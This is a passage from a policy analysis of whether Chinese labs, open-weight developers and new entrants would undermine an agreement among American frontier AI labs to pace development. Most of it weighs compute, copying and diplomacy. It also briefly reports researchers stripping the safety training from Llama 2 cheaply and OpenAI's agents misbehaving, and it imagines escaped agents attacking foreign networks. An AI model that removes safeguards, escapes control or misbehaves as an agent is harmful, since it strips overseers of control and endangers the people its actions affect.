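Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. An outsider in the lead has nobody to copy, so with *m* at 0.5 it would again move at half speed, as fast as the signatories. Gan's simulated follower slowed down after passing the leader for the same reason.

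The outsider's speed *r* is uncertain too, and 1 may be too low. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates, from the length of the tasks that models can complete, that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. But that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which implies an *r* of about 1.4. On those trends, open models would catch up in about 11 months with no slowdown, and in about five if the closed developers halved their speed.

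Other evidence suggests that the trend will not last. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and in the LessWrong analysis the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. Mozilla itself describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. An *r* near 1 fits this evidence better, because a follower that stays roughly the same distance behind the leader must be moving about as fast.

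Assuming constant speeds is a simplification. If recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating the leaders' progress, each month of lead amounts to a larger gap in capability than the last. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, suspects this is one reason the American companies are pulling away again. An agreement to pace development would limit recursive self-improvement, so the signatories would give up a growing advantage as well as some of their current one.

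### What followers take from the leaders

The share *m* matters as much as the size of the lead and is much harder to measure. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into a home-grown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States. The second part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, and the use of American models in research.

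Circumstantial evidence suggests that the American part is substantial. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Z.ai still stayed within months of the frontier. To keep up with so little compute, a lab must use it more efficiently than its richer rivals, learn from them, or both.

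Efficiency certainly accounts for some of outsiders' progress. Qi credits DeepSeek's early success to better algorithms, model designs and training methods. The essay *America First* says Kimi K3 is "definitely borrowing something from US models", but adds that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It mentions independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much each factor contributes, but doubts how confident Leech would be in it. It still concludes that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

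The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign of copying. American developers add safeguards against misuse to the public versions of their models. UK AISI and CAISI tested the models without these safeguards, but a company distilling the public versions would collect few examples of finished attacks. The weakness is only weak evidence of copying, because Moonshot may simply have trained its model less on hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved quickly.

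Anthropic also treats distillation as decisive. It describes two scenarios for 2028, and the one in which America keeps its lead requires the government to disrupt distillation and defend the country's compute advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy, since rivals that copy its models can undercut its prices.

Copying happens in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. If an outsider that publishes its weights took the lead, the signatories could study and adapt its model within days.

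*m* should exclude what a follower learns from papers by universities and other outsiders, because those papers would keep appearing while the signatories slowed down. Only the research that the signatories publish would become scarcer.

An outsider that stole the weights of a signatory's best model would catch up the same day, and *L* in the formula would drop to zero. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take it by stealing weights, distilling models or copying secret methods. A 2024 study by the research institute RAND, which Parrack cites, concluded that the frontier laboratories were not on course to withstand a state's spies without help. Racing does not protect against theft, and Parrack sees the time to improve security as one of the main benefits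 of pacing.

### A nine-to-one advantage in compute

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it, for example by capping the compute that companies use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI, without too much risk to its national security. Parrack concludes that this seems possible, because the American lead in compute is several years and matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

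The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China by Parrack's estimate, and about seven times by Wang's. Both countries divide their compute among several companies, and a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and each extra one adds less. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally capable.

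These two figures fit a rule of thumb that research speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. A signatory could then match its Chinese rival's speed with 29% of its own compute. With 57%, it would have twice the rival's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow even with the remaining 43% going to safety and security. Parrack recommends a similar approach, setting research spending at a chosen multiple of China's.

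If a Chinese laboratory's own research runs at 1/1.9 of the American speed, or about 0.53, copying would have to supply the other 0.47 to explain why the gap has stayed roughly constant. That is close to the 0.5 in the worked example. This check is rough, because Chinese laboratories may use their compute more efficiently, and following a known approach is easier than finding one.

Compute is also needed to run finished models. Parrack argues that even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the American advantage in deployment would rise to about 17 to 1. That assumes the United States matches China's research compute only once. If four American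 laboratories each matched it, the ratio would be about 14 to 1.

Parrack also argues that pacing might not delay a company. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that avoided such setbacks by going more slowly could end up at least as far along as one that rushed. If this is right, signatories that aimed for half speed would lose less than half of their progress.

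The argument from compute applies only to Chinese outsiders. An American outsider such as Amazon could raise its *r* by moving compute from its customers to its own research, and export controls would not prevent this.

### If China pools its compute, gets more of it, or takes the lead

Parrack considers three ways the plan might go wrong. In one, China puts its compute into a single laboratory while American compute stays divided among rivals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, regards this as the main danger. Its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that total national compute matters less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to match American laboratories. CSIS thinks China could already match training runs on about 100,000 chips and might keep up at three to five times that scale, but a single frontier model could require millions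 of chips by 2030.

The square-root rule suggests that if China pooled its compute, the American advantage would shrink but not disappear. If four American laboratories shared the national total equally, each would have 2.25 times as much compute as a Chinese laboratory with all of China's, and would do research about 1.5 times as fast. In practice, China could not devote all its compute to one laboratory's research, because its companies also need compute to serve customers. American companies could respond by pooling their own compute, but they would face the legal obstacles to coordination that Amodei mentions.

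China also has few very large sites to pool. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to examine one of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers. It has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so China would need about fourteen such campuses to match it. Horinger will probably remain far behind until at least 2028. This comparison shows how much building or long-distance networking a pooled Chinese project would require, although it cannot give the ratio between the two countries' total computing capacity.

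Parrack's second objection is that American chip export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. China's own production is small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips provide about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia's, and consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030 because the controls restrict its manufacturing. Chinese companies would therefore gain a great deal from freer access to foreign chips.

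If a Chinese laboratory doubled its compute, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its speed advantage from about 1.9 times to 1.3 times. The Chinese laboratory would need roughly 3.5 times its present compute to match an American one using all of its compute. But a signatory that limited its research compute to twice its rival's would lose that margin if the rival doubled its own. To stay ahead, the signatory would then have to use more compute for research, which would partly end the slowdown.

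The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A signatory that has been holding back can return its reserve compute to research. If a Chinese laboratory got one month ahead, could no longer copy anyone, and advanced at 0.53 of the American laboratory's full speed, the American laboratory would need about two months to catch up. It would need longer if the Chinese laboratory's better models were already speeding up Chinese research, and even a brief lead might be enough for a decisive cyberattack. The signatories would also have to notice within weeks that they had fallen behind, but the available measures of the gap differ by several months.

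## What Chinese labs, open-weight developers and new entrants would gain by staying out

A non-signatory's speed matters only if it stays out of the agreement. People who argue that non-signatories make restraint pointless tend to assume they will stay out, usually with China in mind. Open-weight developers and companies not yet founded could also stay out, but for different reasons, and different authorities could bind them. The groups overlap, since Moonshot is a Chinese lab that publishes its weights. Some developers that publish models also sign agreements, as Meta did with the White House Accord.

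### What Chinese labs have promised

Chinese labs have made safety promises, mostly at home. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made voluntary pledges known as the Seoul Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, Zhipu, DeepSeek and fifteen other Chinese companies signed their own AI Safety Commitments.

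The two documents share some wording. Both call for companies to attack their own models to find severe dangers, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal security bodies. The Chinese document goes further on data and infrastructure security and includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But it leaves out the core of the Seoul text, in which each company names the risks it will not accept and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches them. Singer suggests that such red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

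A company that has set a red line has at least indicated when it would stop. The Chinese signatories and the six American companies in the Accord can keep all their promises without ever slowing down.

The Chinese commitments have state backing. A think tank under the industry ministry announced them, and an industry consortium guided by the ministry led the work. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same consortium produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge. Singer describes these as the foundation for China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could become regulation in the same way.

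So far the government has followed them with guidance and diplomacy and has not limited training. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Since August 2023 the government has required security assessments for many generative AI services open to the public, chiefly out of concern about political content. It could use similar powers to hold back a model that might harm computer networks.

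### Beijing's reply to the call for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to eventually seek China's cooperation on pacing, and meanwhile to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands. He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The state-run newspaper Global Times quoted this prediction in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Two days after the essay appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

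Some coverage presented China's commerce ministry as responding to Amodei too. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) says the ministry called his essay further proof of American technological hegemony. But the Global Times report it cites dates the ministry's statement to several days before the essay and links it to a separate dispute over distillation.

That quarrel had been growing all year. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send over 16 million prompts to its Claude models, and in June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a Chinese industry researcher, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick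 away the ladder". When American officials talked of sanctions in July, China's commerce ministry called the threat "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was still objecting to sanctions in October.

These statements show that Beijing rejects containment. They are weaker evidence that it would reject a limit on both countries, because nobody had offered it one. Amodei's essay combined containment with a mutual limit, which made it easy to dismiss both. Chinese experts interviewed for Qi Xijia's Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) went further, arguing that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who do not are both trying to hold China back.

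In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes Beijing's reaction to geopolitics and thinks it could soften as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. His forecast depends on Chinese labs looking for such signs and reporting them to the government.

### A hotline without limits

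Official contacts were meanwhile progressing faster than the public quarrel suggests. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks would be the first of Trump's administration. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

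The visit produced a regular dialogue between the governments on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round due in November, and an agreement to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and prints both governments' wording, which is almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

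If a swarm of American agents escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick warning through an incident channel might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if a model from its own country caused serious trouble. But as of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also places no limits on what either country can train.

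Trump ruled out anything wider almost at once. The day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later, hours before he signed the Accord, he added that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

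In 2026, the American president publicly refused wider cooperation, but that does not show that Xi would have accepted a serious limit. Xi's public appeals named no restriction on Chinese labs, so he risked little by making them, and they made the United States look like the obstacle. Premise 1 holds for Chinese labs today because neither government has tested whether the other would agree to slow down.

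### Whether Beijing would accept second place

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the main difficulty to Castillo and Chan this way: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A Chinese official reading Amodei's plan would see an agreement meant to preserve an American lead and export controls meant to widen it. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times already believe further restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, and on this view Beijing gains more by waiting than by signing.

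What Chinese labs would gain by staying out depends largely on whether the agreement limits the speed of AI progress or the level of capability. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind American ones. If both countries accept the same speed limit, Chinese labs will still be six months behind when the agreement ends, and Beijing will have given up its chance to close the gap. If both countries instead accept a ceiling, a level of capability that nobody may exceed, and set it where American labs already are, Chinese labs will catch up in about six months at their usual pace. Beijing therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, and Washington a speed limit. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, on how far AI may exceed human ability, resemble a ceiling that rises over time.

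China's record in nuclear arms control fits this reading. It carried out its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later, although it had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand. Neither country has ratified the treaty. But China has declined to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits on warheads. In 2020 a senior Chinese arms control official said his country would be happy to take part if the Americans came down to its level. China accepted an unequal position once it had done the tests it needed, but refused talks that might have kept it from building the arsenal it wanted. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much AI capability China's leaders would regard as enough.

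One argument that China and the United States share an interest in AI safety is that an AI disaster could harm both. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) pointed out that human extinction would include China, and that terrorists armed with AI could attack either country. Xi said at the summit that AI development must always remain "under human control", and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades keeping control of the country's internet, so it has obvious reasons to fear software that nobody controls. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden also agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

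Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A government can want control over AI without wanting to slow its development. Beijing might trust itself to supervise its own labs, rely on the incident channel for accidents abroad, and keep racing. The shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe makes narrow agreements plausible, such as a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, but a common limit on speed would also have to address the disadvantage of being in second place.

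If Beijing agreed, it could bind all the Chinese labs with a single decision. It regulates the companies directly, and none of them could appeal to an independent legislature or expect a court to overrule the party leadership. By contrast, the US government would probably need a new law to limit how fast American developers that refused to sign could advance their AI.

### Beijing's hold over open releases

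The Chinese government is also seeking more control over which models leave the country. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but Chinese companies could still serve foreign users through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

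Under new export rules from China's Ministry of Commerce, technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

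These terms suggest that Beijing wants its companies to keep publishing. Open models have given them a worldwide following, with more than 10 billion downloads according to Global Times, and a government that hopes to lead the Global South in AI has little reason to stop that. But officials can refuse even a simplified licence. If China ever joined an agreement that restricted open release, it could use this legal power to enforce the restriction on models that were not yet public.

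### Releases that joining later cannot undo

If a developer publishes a model's weights in January and joins an agreement in July that forbids models that capable, it can delete its own copy. But by then thousands of other copies may be running in countries that haven't signed it, and their owners can keep using and improving them.

People who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars, leaving its general abilities largely intact. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but anyone who holds the weights can keep experimenting indefinitely, and no supplier can cut off their access.

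An open-weight release by one non-signatory helps all the others. A new company that downloads the best open-weight model starts with that model's abilities and can spend its money on improving them. Even if only a few companies stay outside an agreement, none needs to be further behind the signatories than the best open-weight model is.

The effect is limited because a published model doesn't improve unless somebody spends compute on it, so signatories who keep progressing at an agreed pace will gradually pull ahead of it. An open-weight developer that joins late can still withhold its next model. Running the largest open models also takes a server full of expensive chips, so many of the people who can download one cannot run it at full strength.

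Companies that give models away usually make their money from something else. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips. If closed developers slowed down, free models would lag less behind paid ones, and some customers would switch. Climate economists call this movement of business from restrained producers to unrestrained ones leakage. Staff and investment can move the same way.

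An accident would ruin an open-weight developer's reputation and might lead governments to ban open release. But other people would suffer most of the harm, and it could be hard to prove which copy of a model had caused it. A developer that considers only its own profits will therefore take more risk than the public would choose. Closed developers have the same incentive, but they can see how customers use their models and can block those who misuse them.

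Some open-weight developers have joined safety agreements. Meta and the French company Mistral accepted the Seoul Commitments, and Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord. But the Accord calls for each company to monitor its models in deployment as well as in training. No company can monitor copies that other people run on their own machines, so checks on open models have to come before release.

### The defence of open models

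Zuckerberg's essay makes the best-known case for open release. He argues that it gives more people access to the benefits of AI, prevents a few companies from holding all the power, and makes models safer because outsiders can examine them. He also replies to the objection that open weights help China. He argues that China is good at espionage and weights fit on a small drive, so closing models would keep them from American universities and small companies but not from China.

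Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, takes a harder line. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that there should be no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever". The firm has money at stake, since it invests in start-ups that build on open models and in some that publish them. According to Xinhua's account of the commerce ministry's statement, nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Many of these start-ups also have money at stake.

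The worry about concentrated power is especially strong for a partial agreement, because leading companies that agree on how fast everyone may advance also protect their own position. Global Times quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open source and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The accusation gives outsiders a respectable reason to refuse, though it does not show that pacing is unnecessary. Signatories would have to answer it by showing that the limits bind them as well.

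Outside scrutiny also helps signatories, who need to know how far non-signatories have progressed. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. A closed Chinese lab working in secret would be harder to assess, and its progress might surprise them.

The safety argument for open weights was stronger when models were less capable. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the evidence on open weights and recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting releases at that time. Since then Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, has matched a leading closed model at attacking simulated company networks. Outside researchers can find a flaw in such a model, but the developer cannot fix copies that other people control.

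Even Zuckerberg now makes exceptions to open release, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced because very capable systems would raise new safety concerns. His position leaves room for an agreement that forbids open release only above some level of capability. Andreessen's position would rule out such an agreement, as would the business plan of any company that attracts users mainly by offering its best model for free.

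### New companies and the price of entry

Some leading developers were new entrants not long ago. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by September 2026 it was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to KSL. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and its Grok 3 came close to the best models 19 months later, in February 2025. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, also started in 2023 and took about as long to release R1.

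Restraint by the signatories would make this kind of entry cheaper. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a company that needs 18 months to reach the frontier has to plan for a training run about 3.7 times as expensive as today's. If the signatories' costs took twice as long to grow by the same factor, the run would be about 1.9 times as expensive. If the signatories paused, the company would only have to match today's largest run, and better chips and training methods would make that cheaper than it is now.

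Entry would also be more rewarding. A new company's rivals would have promised not to improve too quickly, so it could offer investors the chance to overtake them and researchers the freedom to work at full speed. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so a lab there could do little to keep researchers frustrated by its limits. Fewer would leave under pacing as Amodei describes it than under a pause, because companies would keep training models and move some of their staff to safety work. Nobody has measured how many would leave, since no agreement has yet slowed anyone down.

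Several young companies have raised a great deal of money without having a product to match the leaders:

- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about 3 billion dollars by April 2025.
- Thinking Machines, under OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised 2 billion in July 2025 in a round led by a16z.
- Reflection AI raised 2 billion in October 2025 to build American open-weight models.

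Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, not counting experiments and failed attempts. A developer with two or three billion dollars could enter the race but probably couldn't stay in it for long.

By the square-root rule linking compute to research speed, a company with a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute would do research at about a third of its speed. If the signatories slowed to half speed, an entrant of that size would still fall further behind if it relied on its own research. It would need a quarter of a leader's compute to keep pace. If the signatories paused completely, any entrant that kept making progress would eventually catch up. In either case, copying and open weights would help the entrant progress faster.

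The entrants most likely to overtake signatories that limit their pace are companies that already exist. The need for compute keeps out most start-ups as long as the signatories keep advancing, but Amazon and Microsoft could turn more of their own data centres over to research or back a promising start-up with cheap capacity.

A start-up also has less to lose from an accident. Its investors can lose only the money they put in, whereas a disaster at a trillion-dollar company would destroy a trillion dollars of shareholders' wealth. If both face the same chance of disaster and the same reward for winning, the start-up has more reason to take the risk.

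Signatories cannot make a contract with a company that does not exist yet, but a law can cover that company from its first day, though only if legislators write the law with newcomers in mind. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with $3 billion in cash and no revenue would fall below that threshold, whereas a rule based on training compute would cover it. A federal executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit their strongest models for review before release, but KSL describes this as voluntary.

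### How the three compare

| Outsider | Main gain from staying out | Time before it threatens paced signatories | Who could bind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | A chance to end the American lead, and customers abroad | Months to a few years, depending on copying and the signatories' pace | The Chinese government |
| Open-weight developers | Users, influence, and sales of other products | None for models already public; otherwise as long as their next advance takes | The home government before release, nobody afterwards |
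| New entrants | High profits, with staff and capital leaving the signatories | About a year and a half or more for a start-up, less for a large cloud company | National law, and the suppliers of chips and cloud computing |

American newcomers have no reason to volunteer, but they are the easiest holdouts to bring in because Congress could apply the same limits to every developer in the country, including Amazon, Microsoft and the companies that publish weights. An agreement that relied on signatures alone would leave them all free to ignore those limits. Anton Leicht warns in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if even one major developer breaks with the others, "we still face almost as much risk."

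For open-weight developers, when a government acts matters more than whether they consent. It has to act before a dangerous model is released, because afterwards it can only prevent later releases. An American law would still leave Chinese open models available for anyone to build on, so it would work best if Beijing used its new licensing powers at the same time.

Chinese labs are the hardest outsiders to bring into an agreement, but they would be the simplest to bind once their government had agreed. They are also close enough to the frontier to overtake signatories that stopped development altogether, so they are the outsiders most likely to give American companies a real reason to refuse restraint. However, companies can also cite China when they have other reasons for not slowing down.

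## Whether fear of outsiders has stopped agreements

The clearest evidence that outsiders prevent restraint would be a deal that two or more labs dropped because another developer had not joined, and would otherwise have carried out. The labs would have agreed on a specific limit, and either trusted each other or had a reliable way to check on each other. Draft agreements, emails or testimony could establish this.

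No developer is publicly known to have abandoned a safety agreement because it feared outsiders would exploit the slowdown. This proves little, because executives with that fear may never draft an agreement. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it counts against the claim that fear of outsiders prevents restraint, because a company that holds back while its rivals carry on was not stopped by that fear.

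### Clauses about rivals in company safety policies

Frontier developers publish policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply. They revise these policies often, so the dates matter. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case in which another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced the framework, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements in that case. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

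Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company reasoned that some protections do little for society unless every developer with equally capable models applies them. Guarding a model's weights, for example, achieves less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from someone else.

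Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

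In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued in the third version of its policy that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Time*, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

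The OpenAI clause and Anthropic's 2024 exception are based on the idea that once another company has created a danger, a developer's own safeguards prevent less of it. Neither is about being overtaken. Anthropic's 2026 wording is much closer to the argument from outsiders, because in it Anthropic predicts that careless developers would take the lead, making the world less safe.

But all these policies govern a company acting alone. The competitors Kaplan had in mind presumably include OpenAI and Google, which would also sign any agreement among the leading American labs. A company that fears its closest rivals has a reason to seek an agreement with them. The policies would be evidence about fear of outsiders only if the company would still refuse to stop once those rivals had agreed to.

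Anthropic also had other reasons for the change. In its announcement, it mentioned the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had admitted that the policy's lines sometimes "turn out to be silly in retrospect". Anthropic might therefore have made the change whatever its competitors did.

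Later statements mention outsiders more directly. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so, and warned against letting "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this warning and notes that Anthropic wanted labs in several countries to take part. This shows that Anthropic worries about developers who stay out, but it had no finished agreement to withdraw from.

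### What changed Amodei's mind

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei made the argument from outsiders in an unusually pure form, concluding that a slowdown would fail even if the signatories had already solved their problems with each other. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Even if every company in the democracies slowed down "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree", he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

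By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown in AI development, even though the authoritarian countries were still outside any agreement. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* ("Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development"), describes his new essay as a turning point. Both of his reasons, the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, concern how dangerous the technology is, and neither made Chinese labs slower or more willing to sign.

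The American lead had not grown much either, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag. In January Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation, and in September he was still asking for tighter controls.

Greater danger can justify a slowdown even if nothing changes in China. In the three-lab example, with *v* at 40 and a 20% risk of catastrophe if they race, A and B hold back only if C's chance of overtaking them is below one in six. If the risk from racing rises to 30% and the other risks stay the same, racing is worth 70 instead of 80, and the cut-off rises to one in three. If the risk under a careless leader also rises by ten percentage points, the cut-off is still about 31%.

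Amodei's two positions are also more alike than they look. In January he already saw a path to "a slight moderation", in which export controls would slow the autocracies and give democracies a lead they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He wanted a common legal framework to handle the race among companies within the democracies. In September he called for much the same measures, but more urgently.

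In November Amodei still ruled out a pause, partly because of authoritarian states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to the objection about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. For Amodei, then, outsiders limit how far and how long the democracies can slow down, but no longer rule out a slowdown.

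A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic's commercial position had improved. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that applied to everyone could protect that lead, but it would also slow the growth Anthropic was promising investors, so it is unclear whether such a limit would serve its commercial interest.

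Amodei's fear of China could affect his decisions even if it is exaggerated. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. If Bauschard is right, executives might turn down a safe agreement because they misjudge the outsider, and better information about Chinese labs could change their minds.

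### Restraint while rivals kept going

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release while its American and Chinese rivals were still free to continue at full speed. Altman had also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, according to Martin.

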